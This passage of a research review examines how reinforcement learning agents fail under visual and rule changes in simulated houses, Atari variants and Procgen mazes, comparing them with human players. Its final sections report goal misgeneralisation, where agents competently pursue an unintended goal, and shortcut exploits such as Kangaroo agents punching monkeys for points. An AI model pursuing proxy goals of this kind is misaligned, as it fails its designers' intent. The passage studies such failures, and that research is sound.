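To test whether larger changes to the image do more harm, Srivastava and colleagues measured how far each change moved the distribution of colours. They pooled the pixels from the 25 starting views and computed the Wasserstein-1 distance for each colour channel. This distance is the average difference between the old and new pixel values when both sets are sorted from dark to light and paired in order. It is measured in grey levels, on a scale from 0 to 255.

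The main counterexample is the new goal object, which lowered PPO's success rate by 36 points but moved the distribution by only about one grey level. In the same four houses, new lighting moved the distribution by about five grey levels, and PPO's success rate was still 0.95. In one of these houses, a new bed lowered PPO's success rate by 41 points, while repainting the house lowered it by 14 points despite moving the colours by around 70 grey levels.

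The slightly different shapes of the replacement objects do not explain PPO's losses. The largest difference was in the house with the fridge, where the replacement changed the distance to the goal's surface by up to 49 centimetres. PPO fell from 0.94 to 0.33 there, but TD-MPC2 stayed at 0.99, so the task was evidently still easy for an agent that either recognised the new fridge or did not need to recognise it.

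Even among changes of the same kind, the size of the colour shift is a poor guide to how much success agents lose. Repainting moved the colours by 71 grey levels in one house and by 8.5 in another, but the average loss of success was nearly the same, at 32 and 31 points. The new lighting and the new sky both moved the colours by between five and six grey levels on average, but PPO kept a success rate of 0.93 under the lighting and fell to 0.75 under the sky. The lighting made the whole image brighter or darker, whereas the sky altered the colour balance inside the rooms. In the house with the fridge, the sky moved red by 17.5 grey levels and blue by only 2.9.

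Changes that shifted colour more tended to cause larger average losses of success. The rank correlation between the two was 0.73 across all the altered houses, where 1 would mean that both put the changes in exactly the same order. But most of that correlation comes from the contrast between repainted houses, which had large shifts and large losses, and all the others. The correlation was 0.37 among changes without repainting and 0.11 among those with it.

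A measure based on sorted values also doesn't account for position, so swapping a dark pixel with a bright one leaves the distribution unchanged. Comparing each pixel with its counterpart in the altered view avoids this problem and gave a higher correlation of 0.86. Neither measure accounts for whether the altered pixels belong to the goal, a wall that the agent uses to find its way, or a vase that it ignores.

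### Why single losses do not add up

Srivastava and colleagues also compared the sum of the losses from single changes with the loss when everything changed at once. They counted the goal and the other objects as one change, which gives five changes in all. PPO's five losses add up to 0.94, which would leave it with no success at all, but its actual loss was only 0.64. TD-MPC2 lost more than the sum, 0.45 compared with 0.34.

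PPO's result is what one would expect if the changes overlap. An episode can fail only once, so an agent already lost among repainted walls cannot lose again because the bed is different. As a rough model, suppose that each change spares a fixed share of the successes, independently of the others. New surfaces left PPO with 63% of its success, the new sky with 80%, and lighting and clutter with 99% each. The object changes must have left it with about 60%, going by the published total. Multiplying these shares by the original 0.94 gives

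0.94 × 0.63 × 0.80 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.60 ≈ 0.28,

which is very close to the measured 0.29.

The same calculation for TD-MPC2 predicts a success of about 0.68, but its success with all the changes was only 0.53. An agent with backup cues would behave like this. For example, if it could reach the bed either by recognising the bed or by remembering the route from the walls, it would still succeed when only one of these changed but fail when both did.

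A further test, in which the changes accumulated step by step, supports this explanation. Replacing only the goal or only the other objects left TD-MPC2's success at 0.98. When clutter, lighting and sky had already changed, replacing the objects lowered it from 0.88 to 0.79. This comparison is crude because it averages over houses with very different results, but it shows why changes that are harmless alone may be harmful together.

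### How the eight types compared

Only two comparisons between types of agent isolate a single difference: PPO with and without colour jitter, and I-JEPA against MAE. In the others, the agents also differ in image size, the number of frames they see or how much of the network is trained.

Colour jitter raised PPO's success from 0.75 to 0.87 under the new sky and from 0.58 to 0.78 with a new goal object, but made no difference on new surfaces. The improvement under the new sky makes sense because the sky alters the colour balance much as the jitter does. New wall materials also bring new patterns, which jitter cannot reproduce by shifting the colours of the old ones.

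The jittered agents' advantage over plain PPO also shrank with training. When surfaces, lighting, sky and objects all changed at once, the jittered agents scored 0.47 after 150,000 steps, against 0.27 for plain PPO. After 300,000 steps the scores were 0.35 and 0.29, and the remaining difference could be chance. Over the same period, the jittered agents improved from 0.84 to 0.93 in the unaltered house where they trained.

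Pretraining did not guarantee robustness either. I-JEPA and MAE did better than plain PPO when the goal object changed, but their scores of 0.53 and 0.47 on new surfaces were below PPO's 0.59. DINOv2 scored higher, at 0.72. It is a larger network and learned from a larger image collection, so the study cannot show which of its features raised its score.

The two world-model agents that trained their own encoders scored 0.71 and 0.75 on new surfaces, well above plain PPO. Srivastava and colleagues consider DreamerV3 undertrained, so its results need some caution. Counting every run, its success rose from 0.77 in the original training houses to 0.84 after the clutter, lighting, sky and objects had all changed, which probably means it hadn't finished learning.

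TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 had the best or joint best result in nearly every column. It outperformed both TD-MPC2 with its own encoder and PPO with DINOv2, so neither TD-MPC2 nor DINOv2 alone accounts for its score. But when everything changed in the hardest house, its score fell from 1.00 to between 0.38 and 0.50, depending on the evaluation run.

### Where the two studies agree

KAGE-Bench's main results are all for PPO, so PPO's results in the house study are the fairest comparison. There, PPO lost 37% of its success when the surfaces were new. This is similar to the average loss for new backgrounds in the platform game, though losses varied widely around the average in both studies. Recolouring a large area can hurt an agent badly, but how much depends on the particular colours and on what the agent saw in training.

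Extra objects did little harm in either study unless they looked like something the agent had to track. Clutter lowered PPO's performance by about 1% in the houses, and extra figures in the platform game had a similarly small effect when they did not follow the camera.

The studies seem to differ on how much changing a small object hurts agents, possibly because the objects have different roles. Changing the character's colour in the platform game lowered performance by 14.1%, while a new goal object in the houses lowered PPO's performance by 38%. The house agent may need to recognise its goal from across a room, and nothing else in the room looks like it. The platform game has no goal object, and the agent succeeds just by running far enough to the right.

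### Why lighting gave opposite results

In the platform game, the three lighting effects reduced success by between 71.4% and 95.5%, and a filter that brightened the whole image reduced it by 95.6%. In the houses, new lighting reduced PPO's success by about 1%.

The type of agent cannot explain this, because both results are for PPO with a convolutional network. KAGE-Bench's strict definition of success explains only part of it, because distance, a less strict measure, still fell by 14% to 26% under the lighting effects and by 20% under the brightness filter.

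The strength of the change is a better explanation. New lighting moved the colours in the houses by only three to eight grey levels out of 255. Several KAGE-Bench tests use settings at or near the end of the scale. The brightness filter is at its maximum, and the contrast filter is at 128, where 1 is normal, which turns almost every colour value into 0 or 255. Cherepanov and colleagues do not report these changes in grey levels, so an exact comparison is impossible, but the changes are clearly much larger than those in the houses.

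How much a change hurts an agent depends on more than its strength. One of the lighting tests used an intensity of 0.5, which is half the default and near the bottom of a scale from 0.1 to 5, yet success fell by 71.4%. These effects add glowing spots to the image, which may act more like new objects than like a brighter room. The new lighting in the houses, by contrast, brightened or darkened everything together.

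The training images may also matter, though neither study tested this. The platform game draws its ground in flat colours, so an agent can rely on exact pixel values. In a simulated house, the same wall can look lighter or darker from different positions, so the agent has to cope with some variation from the start.

Evidence from robots also suggests that policies can tolerate moderate lighting changes. In *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated test of general-purpose robot policies, success stayed between 90% and 100% under new shadows, warmer or cooler light and 500-fold changes in intensity. *Mask World Model* (2026) tested policies on real robots after training them on 50 demonstrations per task. A new tablecloth did the most harm. The study's own method succeeded 27.5% of the time with the new tablecloth, compared with 42.5% with recoloured objects and 56.3% under dimmer or brighter light. As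 in the houses, changes to large surfaces mattered more than changes to light.

But a large change in a room's light may barely change the image. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) describes a robot arm tested at normal light and at about one eleventh of it. The cameras compensated so well that their images were barely darker, so the test provided little evidence of how the policies would handle dark images. The same paper cites a simulated benchmark in which lighting was among the most harmful changes, so the disagreement extends beyond KAGE-Bench and the houses. To settle it, researchers would have to vary brightness in small steps in several environments and compare the drops in performance at equal shifts in the agents' images.

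## Do agents fail when a game is made easier?

An agent may score lower in a changed game simply because the change made the game harder. KAGE-Bench and the altered houses largely avoid this problem by leaving the rules alone. For changes that do affect the rules, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) proposed testing agents on versions of a game that people find no harder than the original.

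Delfosse and Blüml's team call an easier version of a game a simplification. If people who have learned the original game do at least as well on the new version, the new version needs no extra skill. An agent that plays the original well but fails on the new version therefore cannot have failed because of difficulty. The team conclude that the agent relied on a shortcut, meaning something in the original that the game does not require. A failure on a harder version would not support that conclusion, because a player that uses no shortcuts might fail there too.

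### The Pong shortcut

The best example comes from Pong, in which two paddles move up and down and hit a ball back and forth. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and ranges from −21 to 21. The game's program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball constantly, so an agent can place its own paddle by looking at the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) first described this shortcut.

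During training, the opponent's paddle stays close to the height of the ball. A policy that follows the ball's height therefore chooses nearly the same actions, and earns nearly the same reward, as one that follows the height of the opponent's paddle. Training does little to favour either policy, as in the linear example from Song and colleagues, where two blocks of numbers carried the same information.

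In JAXtari's version of the "lazy enemy" variant, the opponent stops moving after it returns a shot and waits until the agent hits the ball. The opponent's position therefore no longer shows where the ball is while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball and the agent's controls work as before. The opponent should be easier to beat because it starts moving late.

Most agents went from winning to losing heavily. PPO's score fell from 18 to −15, which is roughly the difference between winning 21–3 and losing 21–6. DQN, an older algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action, fell from 19 to −15, and three algorithms based on it (C51, i-DQN and MDQN) also lost heavily. But IMPALA, an algorithm designed for training on many machines at once, only fell from 9 to 6, so relying on the shortcut is common but not inevitable.

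The scores show that these agents depend on the opponent's paddle, but they don't fully show how. An agent might steer by the paddle, or it might watch the ball and become unreliable when the paddle is in an unfamiliar place. A more direct test would freeze the opponent at various heights and record where the agent goes. An agent that steers by the opponent's paddle should move to the opponent's height each time. JAXtari also includes a randomly moving opponent, which would allow a similar test.

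The problem does not show in the original game. Delfosse and colleagues point out that the agent gets a perfect score there, and that maps of the pixels that influence its actions look sensible.

### Six algorithms and 15 games with human players

The 2025 study used HackAtari, which by then offered more than 200 game variations. The researchers tested agents on 32 of them, from 17 games. They trained the PPO agents themselves for 200 million frames per game and took the other five types of agent mainly from public collections. Every agent had trained only on the original version of its game. Each result is the mean of the middle half of the scores from 30 episodes, ten for each of three seeds.

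For the human study, the researchers chose 15 of the games and one variant of each. They paid people online to practise the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, play it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then play the variant for 15 minutes. The main text lists 134 participants, but according to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions. By either count, each game had only about nine players.

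The table gives average scores before and after each change.

| Game and change | Kind of change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player turned red | Colour | −2.8 → −0.9 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | Colour | 8.4 → 10.3 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Amidar: different player character | Character | 115 → 360 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 |
| Asterix: different player character | Character and points | 1,358 → 20,384 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 |
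| StarGunner: mountains removed | Scenery | 2,436 → 2,937 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |
| Bank Heist: police cars replace two banks | Gameplay | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| Bowling: only two pins | Gameplay | 110 → 192 | 67 → 80 | 45 → 62 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | Gameplay | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite: ice floes in an easy layout | Gameplay | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
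| Kangaroo: monkeys and coconuts removed | Gameplay | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | Gameplay | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Pong: lazy opponent | Gameplay | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| River Raid: restricted firing | Gameplay | 2,407 → 13,223 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
| Seaquest: enemies removed | Gameplay | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
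| Space Invaders: shields moved | Gameplay | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

People's average score rose in 13 of the 15 games when the games were made easier. IMPALA's score, minus what a player pressing random buttons would get, fell by more than half in 10 of the 15. In the published scores, the same drop occurs in 12 games for MDQN, 13 for PPO and i-DQN, and 14 for DQN. C51 was not available for every game. Bowling counts as a loss for PPO and IMPALA even though their scores rose, because random play scores about 90 with only two pins, and this is subtracted.

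### When only the colour changes

Only two of the 15 variants in the human study change colour alone. The wider set of 32 contains three more, which people did not play. A dash means no agent was available.

| Colour change | DQN | C51 | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | MDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player red | 92 → −2 | 77 → −7 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 96 → −2 | 95 → −2 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 41 → 2 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 259 → 8 | 284 → 15 |
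| Breakout: all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 41 → 23 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | 259 → 103 | 284 → 261 |
| Freeway: all cars black | 27 → 10 | 32 → 18 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | 33 → 26 | 34 → 25 |
| River Raid: new game colours | 14,030 → 439 | – | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | 11,251 → 379 | 15,340 → 234 |

In the two Breakout variants, the effect depended on which objects changed colour. New brick colours did little harm to most agents, while a red ball and paddle reduced PPO's score almost to the level of random play. An agent has to find the ball and paddle to keep the ball in play, but it can return the ball without looking closely at the bricks. With new colours in River Raid, every agent scored less than a random player, who gets about 1,480 points.

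Recolouring did not change the fight in Boxing, and an agent that received object masks instead of the normal image scored 96 both before and after. The pixel agents must therefore have failed because of how they processed the new image. These failures differ from the one in Pong, where the agent seems to be using the wrong object. In Breakout, an agent may well be looking for the right object, the ball, but recognising it by its old brightness.

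The human results are of limited use for interpreting the colour changes, because people saw the games in colour, whereas the PPO agents saw small greyscale images. A red ball that is obvious to a person may be faint in the agent's image. The study does not report the contrast in the greyscale images, so people's success does not show that the agents could see the ball as easily.

### What the gameplay changes test

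Agents can fail on gameplay variants for reasons other than misreading the screen. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys also earns points. Agents learned to punch monkeys and neglected the rescue. Without monkeys, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents found the same shortcut in the JAXtari version of the game.

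Seaquest may be a similar case. The player's submarine earns points by shooting enemies and rescuing divers, and the variant removes the enemies. People's scores more than quadrupled, while PPO's and IMPALA's fell to 0. An agent that had learned only to shoot would get this result even if it recognised every object perfectly. Its policy would be too narrow for the variant, but shooting enemies is a legitimate way to score in the original game.

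In Space Invaders, moving the shields by one position lowered DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, and moving them by three lowered it to 475. MDQN's score fell from 6,183 to 2,863 with the smaller shift and to 820 with the larger one. PPO's score barely changed in either case. All five agents scored lower with the larger shift than with the smaller, so at least some policies depend on the exact positions of the shields.

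The Ms. Pac-Man variant should probably not count as a simplification. It puts the player in a different maze, and people's average score fell by about a third. The researchers suggest that the players were tired, or that they had learned safe routes that did not work in the new maze. They also note that every agent lost much more than the people did. That comparison still shows that people adapted better than the agents, but it does not rule out that the agents' scores fell because the new maze was harder.

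### How well does the human study establish difficulty?

In six games (Asterix, Bowling, Freeway, Kangaroo, River Raid and Seaquest), people improved enough that the 95% confidence intervals for the two versions do not overlap. In the other seven games where the average rose, the intervals overlap. The same people played both versions, so overlapping intervals do not rule out a real improvement, but the evidence is weaker.

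Some of the human players' improvement may come from practice, because everyone played the variant last, after at least 25 minutes with the original, and no comparison group played the original again. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variant, whereas the agents' networks stayed fixed. It is unclear how much people knew about the change beforehand. The sample instructions for Freeway mention that all the cars have stopped, but the researchers later asked participants to identify the change.

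People played some of the games poorly even before they were changed. In Boxing, they averaged −2.8 on the original, below the 1.5 that random play achieves, so a similar score on the red version is almost no evidence about whether that version is harder. In Pong, people lost badly in both versions, so the argument that the lazy opponent makes the game easier depends mostly on the rules of the game, which support it well.

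In Asterix, random play scored 219 in the original and 2,063 in the variant, so the new character evidently came with more valuable objects. Much of the rise in people's scores would have happened even if they had played no better.

The researchers can reply that practice is unlikely to explain the largest improvements, and that the design of the variants supports the same conclusion. Crossing a road without moving traffic is plainly easier, and people's scores doubled. This reply is convincing for Freeway and Kangaroo, but less so for variants that the researchers did not expect to be easier. The poster by Delfosse and colleagues divides the 15 variants into "Strict Simplification" and "No Difficulty Change".

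### The effect of choosing variants on which agents fail

The researchers chose the 15 variants because they expected people to do well on them and most agents had done badly. This choice makes agents look worse on average than they would on a typical easy variant.

PPO lost more than half its raw score on 11 of the 15 variants chosen for the human study, but on only 7 of the other 17. IMPALA did so on 9 of the 15 and 6 of the 17. Some agents scored higher on variants that the human study left out. When the flying enemies in StarGunner stood still, IMPALA's score rose from 166,881 to 878,106 and DQN's from 59,269 to 235,031, although PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244.

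The individual failures still count as evidence despite the selection. Failure on a single easy variant is enough to show that a high score in the original game does not guarantee a general ability to play it, and the failures in the other 17 show that the problem extends beyond the chosen set. But "10 of 15" is not an estimate of how often agents fail when a game becomes easier. To estimate that, researchers would have to choose the variants before seeing any agent's results.

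### What people already know

People start an Atari game with years of experience of the world and often of other games. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this helps. They built a platform game in which the player has to collect a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies and spikes, and they did not tell participants the goal. They then redrew the game to hide familiar cues without changing its structure, rewards or shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version.

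| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects with misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among identical-looking decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
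| All these cues hidden together | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone collected the key before trying the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. People had evidently been using the pictures to guess the rules.

Dubey and colleagues also trained an agent on a smaller version of the game. The agent received a reward only at the end, so the researchers added a bonus for exploring. Hiding the meaning of objects, hiding the objects among decoys, or disguising the platforms made no significant difference to how long the agent took to learn. Only making similar things look different slowed it down, nearly doubling the number of steps it needed. The researchers attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, whose filters respond similarly to things that look similar.

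These agents learned each version from scratch, so the experiment does not measure zero-shot performance. It does show that a game's difficulty depends on who is playing. A redrawn game can be much harder for people and no harder for a new agent. The reverse is also possible, because a version that people find no harder may still require knowledge that the agent lacks. In Freeway, for example, a person knows what a stationary car is before playing.

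Prior knowledge can also mislead people. Like agents, they can rely on a cue that usually works and miss what a particular game rewards. In another small game by Dubey and colleagues, 30 people saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and an agent acting at random collected almost four times as much reward.

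The researchers behind the simplification tests do not deny that people have this advantage. They argue that agents need similar knowledge, such as an understanding of objects and how they interact, and they want tests that reveal when it is missing. They can also point out that the agents had far more practice with the game. At 60 frames per second, 200 million frames is about 39 days of continuous play, while the human participants had less than half an hour before they played the variant. This is a fair reply if the question is whether agents adapt as people do, but it does not show that every agent that failed to adapt had learned a shortcut.

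### Unfamiliar situations without a shortcut

An easier game can contain situations that never arise in the original. In Freeway, every car moves during training, so an agent might sensibly learn to wait when a car is close and cross after it has passed. If the car never moves, the agent may wait until the game ends. It is responding to the risk of a collision, which matters in Freeway, but it had no chance in training to learn how to treat a stationary car.

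Agents' scores on two versions of the game with stopped cars suggest that where the cars stop matters. In the version that people played, the cars stop and some move to fixed positions. In the other, the cars apparently stop at the edge of the screen. PPO, C51 and MDQN scored 39, 34 and 40 in the edge version, better than in ordinary traffic, but only 8, 0 and 0.4 in the version people played. IMPALA scored higher in the version people played (35) than in the edge version (11). DQN and i-DQN did badly in both.

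The failures of PPO, C51 and MDQN seem to depend on where the cars stand. If these agents needed to see moving traffic before crossing, they would have failed in both versions. IMPALA shows the opposite pattern, so one shared shortcut is unlikely to explain all the results. Each policy may behave unpredictably in situations its training did not cover.

The researchers' best answer is that the human players had not seen stationary cars in Freeway before either, yet they crossed without trouble. On this view, a player who understands how the chicken and the cars interact should handle both moving and stationary traffic, so failure shows a lack of understanding even if the agent did not rely on a false cue. They also suggest testing many variants of each game. An agent that trained only on the original and then solved every variant would probably have learned what the game requires.

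That is a reasonable standard for success, but it does not identify the cause of a failure. Explaining a failure as a shortcut requires a more specific prediction. In Pong, if an agent steers by the opponent's paddle, we can predict where it will move when that paddle stops. Saying that an agent "used a shortcut" in Freeway predicts little until someone names the cue and changes it on its own.

### Further tests in JAXtari

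In 2026, Delfosse and colleagues repeated the approach in JAXtari, their set of rewritten Atari games. They trained PPO agents on 15 games, eight of which were not in the human study, and tested them on the ready-made variants without further training. Each agent trained for 10 million steps (40 million frames), a fifth as many as the PPO agents in the earlier study. They used three training seeds and ten test episodes for each.

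Performance fell in most combinations of game and variant. In several games, the agents failed after simplifications, and also after sprite changes that did not affect gameplay. The per-game results appear only as plots, so exact comparisons with the earlier study are difficult. The two studies share several researchers, so the new results extend the earlier work and are not an independent replication.

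The new experiments rule out the possibility that the failures come from some peculiarity of editing an Atari console's memory, because JAXtari involves no memory editing. Its sprite swaps also test new drawings in addition to new colours.

The overall drop is harder to interpret, because many of JAXtari's variants do something other than simplify the game. One Gravitar variant makes the ship use fuel five times as fast, and one Breakout variant shrinks the paddle. A Kangaroo variant penalises punching, so an agent that earned points that way would lose them even if it interpreted the screen as well as before. Enduro is a race in which the player has to overtake other cars. One variant removes all of those cars, which may sound easier but makes overtaking impossible.

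Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some variants change the objective or the best strategy, and they recommend reporting visual changes, rule changes, reward changes and simplifications separately, but their main summary combines them. They also report the average absolute change in score and treat its distance from zero as a sign of consistent collapse. However, this measure counts improvements as well as losses, and even random variation between episodes makes it positive. The signed results are better evidence that performance usually fell.

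No people played the JAXtari variants, so the claim that a variant is easier is based on its design. That may be enough when a variant gives the player unlimited fuel or removes an enemy that earns no points. For a new maze or different sprites, the researchers would need another human study.

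## Do agents recognise their goal by colour or by shape?

A drop in an agent's score after a colour change shows that colour mattered, but not what the agent was looking for. A cue-conflict test is more specific. Researchers train an agent to reach an object with one colour and one shape, such as a yellow line. Because the colour and shape always occur together in training, a policy that heads for anything yellow earns the same reward as one that heads for any line. The researchers then offer the agent two objects at once, one with the old colour and a new shape, the other with the old shape and a new colour, so the two policies lead to different objects. They say that the agent "prefers" the object it reaches first more often.

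The design comes from experiments on how children learn words. An experimenter shows a child an object, gives it an invented name and asks which other objects share the name. People tend to extend the name to objects of the same shape rather than the same colour, texture or size (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*).

A cue-conflict test measures which cue a network follows when two cues disagree. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026), a study of image classifiers, distinguishes this from how much a network depends on each cue in ordinary images. A network could use both cues and still follow the same one whenever they conflict. The ratio of choices can also hide how strongly a network responds to either cue. In an example from *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim,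 Lee and colleagues, 2026), a classifier that follows shape in 8% of cases and texture in 2% gets the same score as one that follows them in 80% and 20%. In a maze, researchers can guard against this by also recording how often or how quickly the agent reaches any object.

### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a test of this kind in Procgen's maze game, where the agent controls a mouse that normally looks for cheese. For training, they replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in each maze. They trained a convolutional network with PPO for 200 million steps. They then tested the agent in mazes that each contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, both placed at random so that position could not favour either.

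The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, far too often to be chance. This count excludes trials in which the agent had to pass through the line to reach the gem. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise navigated the mazes as well as before.

If the designer wanted the agent to collect lines, this is goal misgeneralisation: competent pursuit, under new conditions, of a goal other than the one the designer intended. (The yellow line alone does not settle which goal that was.) Langosco and colleagues contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

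- p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path if some goal-directed agent produced it, averaged over many possible goals;
- p_dev(τ) is its probability if a "device" produced it, meaning a fixed rule for reacting to the surroundings, averaged over many such rules.

A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward and its behaviour is on average more probable under the agent explanation (p_agt) than under the device explanation (p_dev). In a small grid world, the researchers calculated both probabilities for a path that led efficiently to the goal's former location. The negative logarithm of the probability, which is lower for more probable paths, was 14.1 for the agent explanation and 30 for the device explanation. For a path that mostly wandered at random, the values were 72 and 69, so the device explanation fitted slightly better. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger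 environments, and in the maze the researchers relied on observing where the agent went.

Training did not correct the preference for yellow because an agent with that preference earned the same reward as one without it. The Pong shortcut persists for the same reason. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) notes that pursuing the wrong goal can be almost optimal even when training includes a few situations that distinguish it from the right one.

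### Why the maze had to be simpler

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reproduce this result and found a problem with the images. The game draws a screen of 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent, so each square in a 25 by 25 maze is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely in about half and the gem in about a fifth. When visible, they consisted of one to four coloured pixels. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

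A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the two objects disappear independently and that the agent has no preference. It goes to whichever object it can see, and chooses at random if it sees both or neither. It sees only the gem in 40% of trials, both objects in 40% and neither in 10%, so it reaches the gem first in

0.40 + 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 65%

of trials. An agent that always chose the gem when it saw both would score 85%. The measured 89% is therefore hard to explain by visibility alone. Still, the agent often had no real choice to make, and an object of one to four pixels has hardly any shape to recognise.

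Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed these differences by simplifying the game:

- They drew new lines and gems in eight pure colours.
- They used only mazes of 5 by 5 squares, in which the shapes remained visible to the agent.
- They removed dead ends, so that the agent could always reach either object without crossing the other.
- They ended each test episode as soon as the agent reached either object.

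Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours. This made it possible to train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

An agent that pursues only one object will sometimes step on the other by accident. To measure how often, the researchers tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object on the way to the line about 20% of the time. They therefore treat reaching an object first 80% of the time as a full preference for it, 50% as no preference, and 20% as a full preference for the other object.

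The experiments measured capability by average episode length. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, while one acting at random needed about 96. An agent with a strong preference and short episodes is competently pursuing something, whereas long episodes suggest that the new objects have confused it.

### What a colour looks like to the agent

The researchers trained 100 agents, which differed only in their training seed, to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original study, and several had no preference. But when the researchers made the line green, many of the same agents chose the line. The first test alone suggests that agents recognise their goal by colour, but the second suggests that many of them recognise it by shape.

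The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose starts from how a computer stores an image. The agent receives three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow has no grid of its own, because it is red and green together. On a black background, where all three values are 0, the objects look like this:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
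|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |

The yellow line is equally bright in the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find it through either one, and training does not favour one over the other. If an agent that has learned to use only the green channel is given a red line and a yellow gem, it cannot see the line, so it goes to the gem and appears to prefer colour. If it is given a green line and a yellow gem, it sees a line that looks exactly like the one in training, next to a bright object of the wrong shape. With the same policy, it now goes to the line and appears to prefer shape.

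An agent that uses only the red channel does the opposite:

| Choice | Agent using only red | Agent using only green |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Sees both, and the line matches training | Sees only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Sees only the gem | Sees both, and the line matches training |
| Red line or green line | Sees only the red line | Sees only the green line |
| Blue line or yellow gem | Sees only the gem | Sees only the gem |

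In this table, the channel determines which objects the agent can see, and the agent may use shape to choose between them. When it sees both objects, they are equally bright in the channel it uses, so the agent cannot use brightness to choose between them. If it consistently chooses the line, it must be responding to some difference in form.

If agents picked a channel at random, they should have chosen the red and green lines about equally often, but the first 100 agents rarely chose the red line and often chose the green one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the backgrounds caused this difference. The background textures are not equally bright in the three colour channels, so an object can stand out more in one channel than in another. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for the red and green lines were much more alike. The difference also disappeared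 on grey backgrounds, although more of those agents lost capability.

The colour of the test object can therefore change the conclusion of a cue-conflict test. With a red line, nearly all the agents trained on textured backgrounds seemed to recognise their goal by colour. If Langosco and colleagues had used a green line in their mazes, they might have reported a much weaker preference for the gem.

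### How well the channel explanation holds up

A choice between a red and a green line on a black background shows more directly which colour channel an agent uses. The 100 agents split roughly evenly between the two lines. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. Unlike the agents that preferred the green line, those that preferred the red line lost some capability. The researchers suggest that the colours of the walls or the mouse might be responsible.

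The explanation predicts a link between two tests. An agent that relies on the green channel cannot see a red line, so it should choose a green line over a red one and a yellow gem over a red line. An agent that relies on the red channel should choose the red line both times. Ramanauskas and Şimşek compared the two preferences across the 100 agents with a linear regression and found an R² of 0.56, meaning that the choice between the two lines accounts for 56% of the variation in the choice between gem and line. They had expected a closer relationship.

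Agent-8894, named after its training seed, preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. Reliance on the green channel could explain the first preference but not the second, because an agent that could see only green would never choose a red line over a yellow gem. The researchers suggest that the agent learned to recognise the line's shape and had a weaker preference for green.

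Another experiment contradicted the explanation more directly. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, then gave them a choice between a yellow line and a red gem. They expected no ambiguity because red appears in only one channel. In that channel, the yellow line is identical to the training goal, yet the agents split about evenly between the two objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this.

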